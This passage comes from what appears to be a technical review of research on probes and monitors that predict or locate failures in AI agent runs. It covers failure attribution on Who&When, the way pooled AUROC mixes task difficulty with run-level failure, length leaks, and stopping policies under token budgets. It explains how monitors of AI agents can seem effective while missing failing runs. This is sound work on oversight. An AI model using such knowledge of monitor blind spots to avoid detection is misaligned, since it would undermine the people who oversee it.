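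Accuracy did not improve. The agent still gave consistently wrong answers to all four questions it had consistently answered wrongly before, and accuracy tended to fall slightly on the questions where variation fell most. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in general, since it can strengthen a wrong interpretation. They suggest using similarity to decide which questions deserve more runs or a human check. In the first version of their paper, they tested a form of this on a harder benchmark, using similarity to decide how many extra answers to sample. It helped only modestly, and a simpler method based on the agent's outputs did just as well.

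## Locating the step at which a run went wrong

To repair an agent, a developer needs to know which step caused the failure. Researchers call finding that step "failure attribution". Unlike forecasting, it can use the whole run, including the steps after the mistake, but it must identify one step.

Locating the faulty step is hard even when a probe scores steps well. If a run has 29 steps and the probe ranks the faulty step above a randomly chosen other step 90% of the time, then on average 2.8 of the 28 other steps score higher than the faulty one.

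### Three steps that could count as the failure

It's also unclear which step the method should find. Suppose an airline's AI agent has to move a customer to the cheapest flight on 12 May, and the fare allows only one change. The last column gives an invented probability that the agent would still succeed if it continued from that point.

| Step | What happens | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the request | 90% |
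| 2 | It looks up the booking | 90% |
| 3 | It searches for flights on 21 May by mistake | 50% |
| 4 | It sorts the flights by price | 45% |
| 5 | It selects the cheapest one | 40% |
| 6 | It checks that the fare allows a change | 40% |
| 7 | It changes the booking | 0% |
| 8 | It tells the customer that the change is done | 0% |
| 9 | The customer objects, and a second change produces an error message | 0% |
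| 10 | The agent apologises and ends the conversation | 0% |

The first error is at step 3, the point of no return is at step 7, and the first visible symptom is the error message at step 9. A developer would want to fix the agent's date handling at step 3. A monitor that blocks harmful actions could wait until just before step 7. Someone skimming the log would probably notice step 9 first.

Most work on attribution looks for the first error but defines it by its consequences. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a step a decisive error if the run would succeed after replacing the action at that step with a correct one, keeping everything before it, and letting the system continue. The target is the earliest such step. In the airline example, steps 3 and 7 both qualify, because the agent could have checked the date before changing the booking, so the target is step 3. The definition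 is inexact because agents act partly at random. Even after a correction at step 3, this agent would still fail one time in ten.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the usual benchmark for locating the failing step. It contains failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents, each with one annotated failing step. *DeFA* (2026) describes an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears at step 19. The annotated error is step 16.

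In another run from the benchmark, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents make more mistakes in later steps as they try to recover. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". The later steps can look worse than the click that caused them, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick a step after the original error.

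### Probing a model that reads the transcript

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a linear probe can find the annotated step. The researchers passed the same transcripts through seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and kept each model's hidden state at the last token of every step. These hidden states therefore reflect how a model processes the transcript, not what the agent computed when it acted.

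The label is 1 for the failing step and 0 for all others. In the part of the benchmark with short runs, which average nine steps, there are about eight negative examples for each positive one. Zheng and colleagues compensate by weighting each positive example by

π = (N − N₊) / N₊

where N is the number of steps in the training transcripts and N₊ the number of failing ones. With nine steps per transcript, π is 8, so the failing steps together count as much as all the others. The predicted step is the one with the highest score in its transcript.

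The table compares the probe with prompting the same model to name the failing step. It shows the share of transcripts in which each method found the exact step. The prompting results use the best of three strategies for each model. The long runs average 29 steps.

| Reader | Short runs, prompt | Short runs, probe | Long runs, prompt | Long runs, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
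| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6% | 44.4% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Llama 1B | 20.6% | 36.5% | 3.6% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 7.1% | 21.4% |

The probe does better in every row. Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap" and conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that they don't express. But the probe was trained on annotated transcripts from the same benchmark and the prompted model wasn't, so the probe could have learned where errors usually occur in these transcripts, or which kind of agent usually makes them. The prompted models are also a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues found that choosing a step at random is right 16.4% of the time on the short runs and 5.8% on the long ones.

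Larger models can find the step by reading the text. Zheng and colleagues prompted five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which reached 43 to 52% accuracy on the short runs and 25 to 39% on the long ones. This matches or beats the probes, so the probe results don't show that hidden states contain anything a good reader couldn't get from the transcript. The probes' advantage is that a small model can produce the hidden states they need in a single pass.

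The numbers are also uncertain. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so the best result on long runs would be 8 out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 49%. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe at two places in every layer, or 56 probes for a 28-layer model. A probe with a true accuracy of 15% would get at least 8 of 28 right about 5% of the time. If they used the test transcripts to choose the best place, some of the reported accuracy would be luck.

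Zheng and colleagues also intervened in the models. They used the training transcripts to find attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that concentrate on the failing step when the model is about to answer. They chose a step by a vote among these heads, then added a signal for that step's number to other heads that strongly influence the number the model outputs. This "grafting" beat the best prompt for every model on both parts of the benchmark. For Qwen 7B on short runs, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 30.2%, still well below the probe's 47.6%.

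Grafting shows that some heads attend to the failing step more reliably than the model names it. The inserted signal comes from the heads' vote rather than the direction the probe learned, so grafting does not test the probe. It also pushes the model towards a particular answer, so it can't show whether the model would otherwise have used the information.

### Using later steps as evidence

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues try to use downstream contamination as evidence. Their method, SOAP, also uses a reader model and averages that model's hidden states over the tokens of each step. It finds the main directions in which steps from failed runs vary, without labels for the failing steps. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions should mostly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP then selects a range of these directions and gives a step a high base score S if its averaged hidden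 state has only a small component along them.

The second stage adds evidence from later steps. If wᵢₜ is the share of step t's attention to earlier steps that goes to step i, the corrected score is

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γ · (∑ wᵢₜSₜ) / (∑ wᵢₜ)

Both sums run over the steps after i, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that in the airline run, step 3 has a base score of 0.6, step 7 has 0.7 and step 9 has 0.9. If only steps 7 and 9 attend to step 3, and they do so equally, their scores average 0.8. With γ = 0.5, the score of step 3 rises to 1.0. Only step 10 comes after step 9, so if step 10 has a base score of 0.1, the score of step 9 rises to 0.95, and SOAP correctly picks step 3.

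Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, the correction doesn't depend on how much total attention a step receives. A step that receives 1% of the attention of every later step gets the same correction as one that receives 50%, so an irrelevant early step can gain as much as the real cause.

With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the reader, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of short Who&When runs and 34.5% of long ones. The best prompting method with the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP needs no step labels for training, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labeled fifth of each dataset to choose the layer, the range of directions, the attention layers and γ. For the long runs, they chose all four settings using only about 12 transcripts.

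Jin and colleagues found that the failing step barely stands out in unprocessed hidden states. They measured this with the silhouette index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two groups form separate clusters. The best value for failing steps against all others was 0.17 on long runs and 0.03 on short ones. They therefore trained a network, ReCast, on labeled runs to transform the hidden states of a 27-billion-parameter model, which raised these values to 0.59 and 0.29. ReCast found the exact step in 33.3% of long runs and 45.4% of short ones, close to SOAP's results.

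Jin and colleagues made a fairer comparison with text on two other benchmarks, where they trained ReCast and ASCon, a method that uses no hidden states, on the same failed runs. ReCast was right in 84.1% of cases against ASCon's 83.0% on one benchmark, and in 91.4% against 82.7% on the other. Hidden states may therefore add between one and about nine points, though some of that gain may come from differences in the networks. These accuracies are for test runs from the same collection as the training runs. On Who&When and a further benchmark, TraceElephant, ReCast was trained on a different collection and was right in only 27 to 45% of cases.

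A short list of suspect steps might be enough for a developer. On one part of TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the correct step among its top five in 78% of runs, although it ranked that step first in only 36%. But a single random guess was right about 12.6% of the time there, so five different random guesses could succeed in up to 63% of runs.

### A rule that uses only length

Subhnil and colleagues studied written reasoning on mathematics problems, not agent runs. They looked for the point of no return rather than the first error, and defined it as the first step after which the chance of a correct answer, estimated from sampled continuations, stays at 10% or less.

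Suppose the chances of success from steps 0 to 5 are 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0 and 0. The chance first falls to zero at step 2 but rises again at step 3, so the failing step is step 4, from which the chance stays at zero. This definition avoids identifying a step as the failure if the model later recovers from it. However, it depends on later steps, so a monitor with data only up to step 2 may be unable to determine whether step 2 is the failing step.

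The probe trained on final outcomes estimates the chance of success after every step. It missed attempts lost at a single step more often than attempts in which a correct answer had stayed within reach, even after controlling for the initial chance of success, length, answer position and difficulty. The difference in miss rate was 12.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 3.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model's probe gave lower estimates at the failing step than at other steps in similar positions, so it contains some information about where an attempt failed.

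Subhnil and colleagues then trained a "pointer probe" to pick the failing step from a completed attempt. They compared it with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through, without using the hidden states. For example, a fraction of 0.7 would give step 14 in an attempt with 21 steps numbered from 0. The typical failing step came 70 to 75% of the way through. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step.

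At 4 billion parameters, the pointer probe was correct for 46.3% of attempts and the length rule for 46.9%. A single probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 points, but only with one of two training settings. At 8 billion parameters, the only probe tested was one that estimates the chance of success at each step. It was correct for 40.5 to 42.9% of attempts, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

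This doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the information. The labels come from only 4 to 16 continuations per step, and two sets of labels disagree about the type of failure for 84 of the 815 attempts they share. In about half of the attempts, the hidden state that should represent the last step came from an earlier step. Still, a trained probe can reach 46% without doing better than a guess based on length. The main comparisons in the three agent studies don't include a rule with a fitted position, so some of the accuracy they report could also come from length.

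### Predicting a failure or recognising one

Even when the failing step is known, researchers have to decide which steps around it to use for training. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, a robot-control study, tested this choice with a probe meant to raise an alarm before the failure begins. The study defines the onset of failure as the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over, which is closer to the first visible symptom than to the first error. A Gemini model labeled the onsets from video.

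The researchers trained the same probe with four ways of labelling failed runs, and labelled every step of successful runs as a success. The scores combine the share of failures detected by the onset with the false-alarm rate, for rates up to 40%. A perfect probe would score 100%, and random alarms at most about 20%. All three columns are for situations that were not in the training data.

| Steps labeled as failure | Remaining steps of failed runs | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
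|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset | Left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before the onset | Earlier steps count as successes, later ones left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| All steps of the run | None | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| From 2.4 seconds before the onset to the end | Earlier steps count as successes | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

For new skills, the probe trained on steps before the onset scored 39.0, and the one trained mostly on later steps scored 17.0, no better than guessing. The researchers argue that states recorded after the onset show what a failed run looks like, not what leads to one.

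However, part of this difference is built into the labels. The weaker probe learned to treat the early steps of failed runs as successes, so it did not flag them. The first and third rows give a cleaner comparison because they label the steps before the onset identically and differ only in whether they include the steps after it. Including those steps lowered the score from 39.0 to 21.6 for new skills, but only from 40.2 to 38.4 for new tasks. On a smaller benchmark, the differences for new tasks were within the variation between data splits. Leaving out the later steps therefore seems to help, but how much depends on how unfamiliar the situation is.

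Most of the agent probes discussed earlier train on the final outcome (the third row). In the ALFWorld run where the agent repeated the same failed command more than thirty times, most of the training examples labeled "failure" would come from after the agent got stuck. A probe could score well on such runs by recognising the repetition. To test whether it gives any earlier warning, researchers would have to count only alarms raised before the repetition began.

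## Whether a probe detects a failing run or only a hard task

A predictor can achieve a high AUROC without using any information from the runs it scores. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) consider a predictor that gives every run the failure rate of its task. For example, the same agent attempted two Django tasks from SWE-bench Verified ten times each, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. The predictor gives each run of the first task a score of 0.1 and each run of the second a score of 0.9.

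The ten failed runs and ten successful ones make 100 pairs, in which a tie counts as half.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Scores (failed, successful) | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10973 | 10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9, 0.1 | 81 |
| 10914 | 10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 10973 | 10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 10914 | 10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 |

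The total is 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Every pair within a task is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. The predictor separates the hard task from the easy one, but it gives no reason to stop one run of a task rather than another.

### Why pooled AUROC mostly compares tasks

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues write the pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

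Here w is the share of pairs whose two runs come from the same model on the same task, and A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs. In the Django example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82, which again gives 0.90.

The weight w shrinks as a benchmark adds tasks. With 250 tasks like each of these two, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.90, but only 4,500 of the 6.25 million pairs (0.07%) would compare runs of the same task. In the collections of runs that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of pairs compare different combinations of model and task, so raising A_within from 0.5 to 1.0 without changing A_cross would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC.

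A high pooled AUROC can't distinguish a monitor that recognises failing runs from one that only recognises hard tasks, because both can rank runs of different tasks correctly.

Distinguishing a failing run from a hard task requires repeated runs of the same task by the same model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, shows that task difficulty is a confound when comparing one agent's successes and failures across tasks, as is agent ability when comparing different agents on one task.

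EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested text-based behavioural predictors on three public collections with repeated runs. SWE-agent has 80,036 coding runs by three Llama-3 models, SWE-rebench has 67,074 by Qwen3-Coder-480B, and LiveClawBench has 6,834 by 17 models in ten domains. The predictors use features such as message lengths, errors, repetition and the words in the transcript so far.

| Collection | Predictor | Pooled | Within task |
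|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Failure rate of the model on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| SWE-agent | Issue text and repository name | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| SWE-agent | Behaviour in the first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-agent | Behaviour in the first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| SWE-rebench | Failure rate of the model on the task | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| SWE-rebench | Behaviour in the first 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
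| LiveClawBench | Difficulty tier and domain | 0.826 | 0.500 |
| LiveClawBench | Behaviour in the early turns | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

On LiveClawBench, two labels that the benchmark's creators assigned before any run had a higher pooled AUROC than a predictor that used the run itself. A predictor that used only the outcomes of a model's other attempts at the task did better still, with a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding the whole current trajectory raised it to 0.923.

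EarlyEval, a published monitor, shows the same pattern on SWE-rebench. Before the agent had done anything, the monitor's pooled AUROC was up to 0.72, but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5. The within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps.

### Hidden states from ten attempts at each task

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested whether hidden states contain information about a run that text features miss. They replayed trajectories that Silva and colleagues had collected, in which Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each attempted the same 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times.

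EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns. They took the hidden state at the last token the agent had written, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the run would fail. The within-task AUROC can include only tasks with at least one success and one failure, which left 142 tasks for Laguna and 174 for Qwen3.6.

The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. After correction for multiple tests, a single combination of turn and layer was significant, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen3.6. With a standard error of 0.0193, the Laguna data could detect a within-task AUROC of 0.554 with 80% probability:

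0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues conclude they can rule out values of about 0.554 or more for Laguna. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a test with 80% power misses a true effect of that size one time in five. The data make a strong signal at these early turns very unlikely, at least for this kind of probe, but a value such as 0.53 remains possible.

A probe could also predict the trajectory's length from the hidden states (R² up to 0.98) and identify the repository (AUROC up to 1.00). Both kinds of information could help a probe recognise hard tasks.

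A length baseline with only three features beat the best failure probe on the pooled measure, by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. The baseline's within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503, close to chance. After one turn, most of the context is the instructions and the bug report, which are the same in every attempt at a task, so the baseline may be using the length of the bug report as a rough measure of difficulty.

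The probe lost to this baseline even though length can be read from the same hidden states. The probe has 2,048 weights to estimate and the baseline has only three, so the probe may have fitted noise in the training runs. If it failed to use the information about length, it may also have missed weak information about whether the run was failing. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues point out that their procedure reaches an AUROC of 1.000 when a feature contains the outcome, but this control only shows that the procedure works for an extremely strong signal.

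### Later steps and weaker models

Information specific to a run does appear as the run goes on. In the SWE-agent collection, the within-task AUROC of the behavioural predictor rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty. Runs that end early drop out of the later comparisons, which alone could produce this rise, so EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues followed the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. For the two models in the hidden-state experiment, text features reached 0.656, but only with the complete trajectory.

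On SWE-rebench, by contrast, the behavioural predictor stayed at chance for all twenty turns. This may be partly because the agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model than the Llama models in the SWE-agent collection. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was lower for more capable models (correlation −0.66), at 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The Llama models in the SWE-agent collection show the same trend, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.569 for the 405-billion version.

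The figures for single LiveClawBench models are rough. The benchmark gives only about 1,000 same-task pairs across all 17 models, or roughly 59 per model. With so few pairs, a predictor that guessed at random would typically score within about 0.08 of 0.5. The weakest model's 0.832 is well outside that range, while the figures for the two strongest are consistent with guessing. The models also differ in more than capability, so EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues treat the trend as an association.

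Results from models with a few billion parameters may overstate how well monitoring would work on the best current agents, because weak agents often fail in visible ways, such as repeating an invalid command. A strong agent is more likely to submit a reasonable-looking patch that misses one requirement, so its run may look like a successful one until the end.

### Run length and checkpoints that depend on the future

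Some studies evaluate a monitor after a fixed fraction of the run, such as the first 25%, which reveals how long the run will be. A 12-turn run is cut after turn 3 and a 40-turn run after turn 10, so a monitor that receives ten turns can infer that the run will be long. Failed runs are often longer, so this can help the monitor predict failure, but a run's final length isn't known while it is still in progress.

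EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues measured this leak with Automata, a published monitor that reduces a transcript to a sequence of states. Their reconstruction of Automata had an AUROC of 0.630 when they cut each run at 25% of its length, but 0.566 when they cut at a fixed turn that left about as much of the run visible. The final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from the final length, which a live monitor would not have.

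Length can also affect a measure that has no such leak. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench to test a detector that needs no labeled failures. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each number in the hidden state over successful runs, then measured how far each step of a new run was from that mean. The run's score is the largest of these distances.

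The detector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for the number of steps alone. Removing the part of the detector's score that was predictable from the logarithm of transcript length lowered its AUROC to 0.679. The score tends to rise with length because it is the largest distance among the steps, and the largest of 30 distances will usually exceed the largest of 10 even if all the steps are equally normal.

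But length can't explain the whole result. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 on the airline tasks but 0.456 on the retail tasks, because failed retail runs were slightly shorter. The hidden-state detector reached 0.783 on airline and 0.794 on retail. These figures still pool different tasks within each domain, so the detector may be recognising unusual or difficult requests. The figures are also uncertain because there were only 64 successful runs.

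### How good a monitor must be before stopping runs pays

An operator should use a predictor differently depending on whether it detects hard tasks or failing runs. Knowing which tasks are hard helps the operator decide how to allocate computation among them. Stopping a run halfway to retry the same task makes sense only if the next attempt is likely to be better.

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses in a simulation that replays recorded runs under fixed token budgets. The aim is to solve as many different tasks as possible. At each step, a policy chooses a task, and the simulation draws one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracts its tokens from the budget. If the run succeeded, the task counts as solved and leaves the pool.

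The simplest policy, round-robin, runs the tasks in turn. Budgeted Thompson sampling instead keeps a probability distribution for each task's success rate. It draws a value from each distribution, divides it by the task's average cost and runs the task with the highest result. The distributions can start from another model's results. For example, if Qwen3.6 solved a task in nine of ten attempts, Laguna's distribution for that task starts as Beta(10, 2), which has a mean of 0.83.

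Choosing tasks well makes a large difference when the budget is small. With 2 million tokens and Qwen3.6 as the agent, round-robin solved 53 tasks on average and Thompson sampling solved 162. A policy that knew every task's true success rate solved 173.

Stopping runs did not help. On 250 tasks with Laguna as the agent, a policy that only stopped runs, using Automata after five turns, solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling and did no better than round-robin. Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with the monitor than without it, a difference that chance could explain. This was despite the simulation slightly favouring the monitor, since it counted only the tokens a stopped run had already used.

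EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues then replaced Automata with artificial monitors of known quality. Stopping runs after five turns helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. When the artificial monitor made most of its errors on hard tasks, the AUROC needed rose to between 0.90 and 1.00.

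On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. This is because a good allocation policy uses a small budget on tasks the agent nearly always solves, so there are few failing runs to stop.

These thresholds depend on the tasks and the budget, and they apply only to stopping a run. A monitor that flags results for a person to check might be useful at a much lower AUROC. The allocation policies also used information that an operator may lack, including the average cost of each task and another model's record on it. That record was very useful because success rates for Qwen3.6 and Laguna were strongly correlated (0.86). For a task that nobody has attempted, the operator would have to estimate difficulty from the description.

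*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. They trained small language models as monitors that read the last three steps of a coding run and stopped it if failure looked likely. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor's AUROC at step 5 was about 0.64. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5% while keeping 99% of successful runs. On part of SWE-bench Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it reduced that cost by 30.6% and kept 91.6% of successful runs.

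The two results are compatible because StopLoss is compared with running every task once to the end, not with a policy that moves the budget to easier tasks. Giving up on hard tasks lowers the cost per solved task even if the monitor cannot distinguish between runs of the same task. Suppose an agent attempts ten easy tasks, of which it solves nine, and ten hard ones, of which it solves one, at a cost of $1 each. It pays $20 for ten solutions, or $2 each. A monitor that stops every hard task after $0.20 reduces the total to $12 for nine solutions, or $1.33 each, a third less. Because the StopLoss data include only one run per task and agent, they cannot show how much of the saving comes from giving up on hard tasks.

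### The same test on written reasoning

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a similar gap in models that reason towards a single answer. He began with a method that ignores the question and the reasoning, and predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's other attempts at the same problem. On 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers to mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Published AUROCs for probes of hidden states range from 0.79 to 0.95.

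Bulut then reconstructed a probe that Joey David published in 2025, which predicts correctness from the first few tokens of reasoning. He used 256 attempts at each of 128 problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). The within-problem AUROC did not differ significantly from chance at any of the ten points he tested, up to token 512.

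The pooled score also fell quickly, to 0.586 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onwards. Bulut suggests that the hidden state right after the question still reflects the question, and that this information fades from the hidden state at the latest token as the model writes. The decline is hard to explain if the probe is detecting a failing attempt, because evidence about the attempt should accumulate.

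A probe trained on pooled data may miss information about individual attempts, since differences between problems dominate its training. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's mean hidden state from all attempts at that problem, and trained a new probe on what remained:

h′ = h − (mean hidden state of all attempts at the problem)

Bulut tested this problem-centred probe on problems it had not been trained on. It was at chance (0.490) at token 4, reached 0.556 at token 32, with an interval of 0.522 to 0.588, and was between 0.52 and 0.54 at later points. This is weak evidence for a small signal, because he ran the test after seeing his main results, 0.556 is the highest of ten points, and probes trained on shuffled labels averaged up to 0.54.

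When he trained a separate probe for each problem, three of the 22 problems stood out, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. These three accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered with almost no reasoning. So some failures are detectable from the start, but they are a small minority, and some of them have an obvious sign in the text.

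The problem-centred probe also isn't ready for use as a monitor. Computing a problem's mean requires no outcome labels, but it does require several attempts at that problem, and an agent working on a new bug has made only one.

### What the weak results leave open

Several choices in the agent experiment could have hidden a real signal. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues used only linear probes, on four of the models' layers and at one token position per prefix, and they trained the probes on all tasks together. For text features, they also trained a model on comparisons between runs of the same task, which scored 0.547 after five turns. They report no such test for hidden states.

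The prefixes also cover only the first ten turns. Runs in the full collection are typically much longer and contain few edits, so many agents had probably not edited the program by then. The hidden states of an agent that later ruins a correct patch may not yet differ from those of a successful run. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the Coherence Collapse that Kim and colleagues describe.

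To limit memory use, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues also excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the number of usable Laguna tasks from 203 to 142. Excluding whole runs avoids the leak that truncation would have caused by making the visible part of a run depend on its final length. But it also removes the long runs, in which drift should be most common.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) suggests that reading more of the hidden states may help. The study used a different kind of model, with 2.6 billion parameters, that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe averages the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and combines three layers from all four passes. On synthetic logic questions, it scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect answer to the same question 74% of the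 time.

That is far above Bulut's 0.496, and question difficulty can't explain it. But the result comes from 73 pairs, so its 95% interval is about 64% to 84% if the pairs are independent. The same comparison was inconclusive on a set of school math problems and on a second version of the model. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the text already contained much of the information.

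### Why small models in text games score higher

Ruan and colleagues report much higher AUROCs for hidden-state probes on agents. In the crafting game TextCraft, their probe predicted failure after a single round with an AUROC of 0.86 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.81 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The highest AUROC in *Goal-Drift Probes*, 0.989, also comes from a 7-billion-parameter model in a text game. Neither study reports a within-task AUROC.

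The choice of measure probably explains a large part of the gap. The TextCraft data contain 100 tasks with eight runs each, so at most 1% of the pairs of runs used to compute the AUROC after round 1 can come from the same task. No task is in both the training and test sets, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common, such as a recipe with many ingredients.

Ruan and colleagues argue that hidden states reveal failure before behaviour does, because a predictor based on behaviour was barely better than chance in the first round. That predictor used the agent's token probabilities, the number of tokens, the context length and a count of earlier errors. Apart from context length, these carry little information about the task's difficulty, whereas the hidden state reflects the whole task description. A probe that only recognised hard tasks would therefore also beat this predictor.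 A fairer baseline would take the task description as input.

The run-level signal may also be stronger in these games because the agents are small, and weaker models seem to fail more predictably. Many runs are also so short that the first action can determine the outcome, whereas the first turn of a coding run might only list the files in a directory. Ruan and colleagues also chose the best layer for each model, while EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues averaged over four fixed layers. Both read the last token of the agent's output, so token position doesn't explain the difference.

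The best hint in these results that the probe detects something about the run itself comes from WebShop, the online shop. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.591 in round 1 to 0.896 in round 3. The task description is available from the start, so a probe that only judged difficulty from the description should have done well in round 1. The rise might mean that the probe detects a bad search or a wrong product. But search results can also show that a request is hard to satisfy, in which case every run of that task would look worse by round 3. Ruan and colleagues have four runs of each WebShop task, so they could test this with their existing data.

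### Checks that would settle the question

A convincing study would run the same model on each task several times and report the within-task AUROC next to the pooled one. The number of tasks matters more than it might seem, because tasks that the agent always or never solves contribute nothing. If U tasks each have P failed and N successful runs, a useless predictor's within-task AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

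σ = √((P + N + 1) / (12 · P · N · U))

This follows from the formula that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues give for tasks of any kind. Detecting a true value of 0.55 with 80% probability requires 2.8σ to be no more than 0.05. With ten runs per task, that takes about 115 tasks if each task's runs split evenly between success and failure, and about 320 if they split nine to one. Only 35 to 41% of the tasks in the hidden-state experiment had mixed outcomes, so at that rate a study would need to start with roughly 300 to 900 tasks.

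The probe should also be compared with predictors that have no information about how the run is going, such as one that uses only the task description or a probe on the hidden state just before the agent's first action. If the failure probe doesn't improve on them as the run continues, it has probably learned only about the task. Another baseline is the task's past failure rate. As Bulut notes, leaving the scored run out of that rate gives each failed run a slightly lower failure score than the successful runs of the same task. The baseline's within-task AUROC is then exactly 0, so the probe should be compared with 0.5 instead, because a probe can beat 0 and still be useless.

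Researchers should cut runs at a fixed number of steps and follow the same set of runs from one cut to the next. They should compare the probe with a length baseline and a text model that reads the same prefix. For a fair test of the hidden states, they should also train a probe on differences between runs of the same task and test it after the agent has made its main decisions.

If a monitor is meant to save computation by stopping runs, the study should compare it with a policy that uses the same amount of computation on the tasks most likely to succeed. Beating a policy that finishes every run is much easier, and a monitor can do it by recognising hard tasks.

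## Whether probes transfer, and whether the model uses what they read

A probe that passes all of these checks may still fail when conditions change, for example when the agent gets a new prompt format, reasons for longer or reads text written by an attacker. Even a reliable probe may read information that doesn't affect what the agent does next.

### Forecasts made before the model answers

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or coding problem. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they can only be estimating how hard the problem is for that model. This differs from how hard people find it. On competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results, the probes' estimates predicted the model's failures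 better than the students' scores did.

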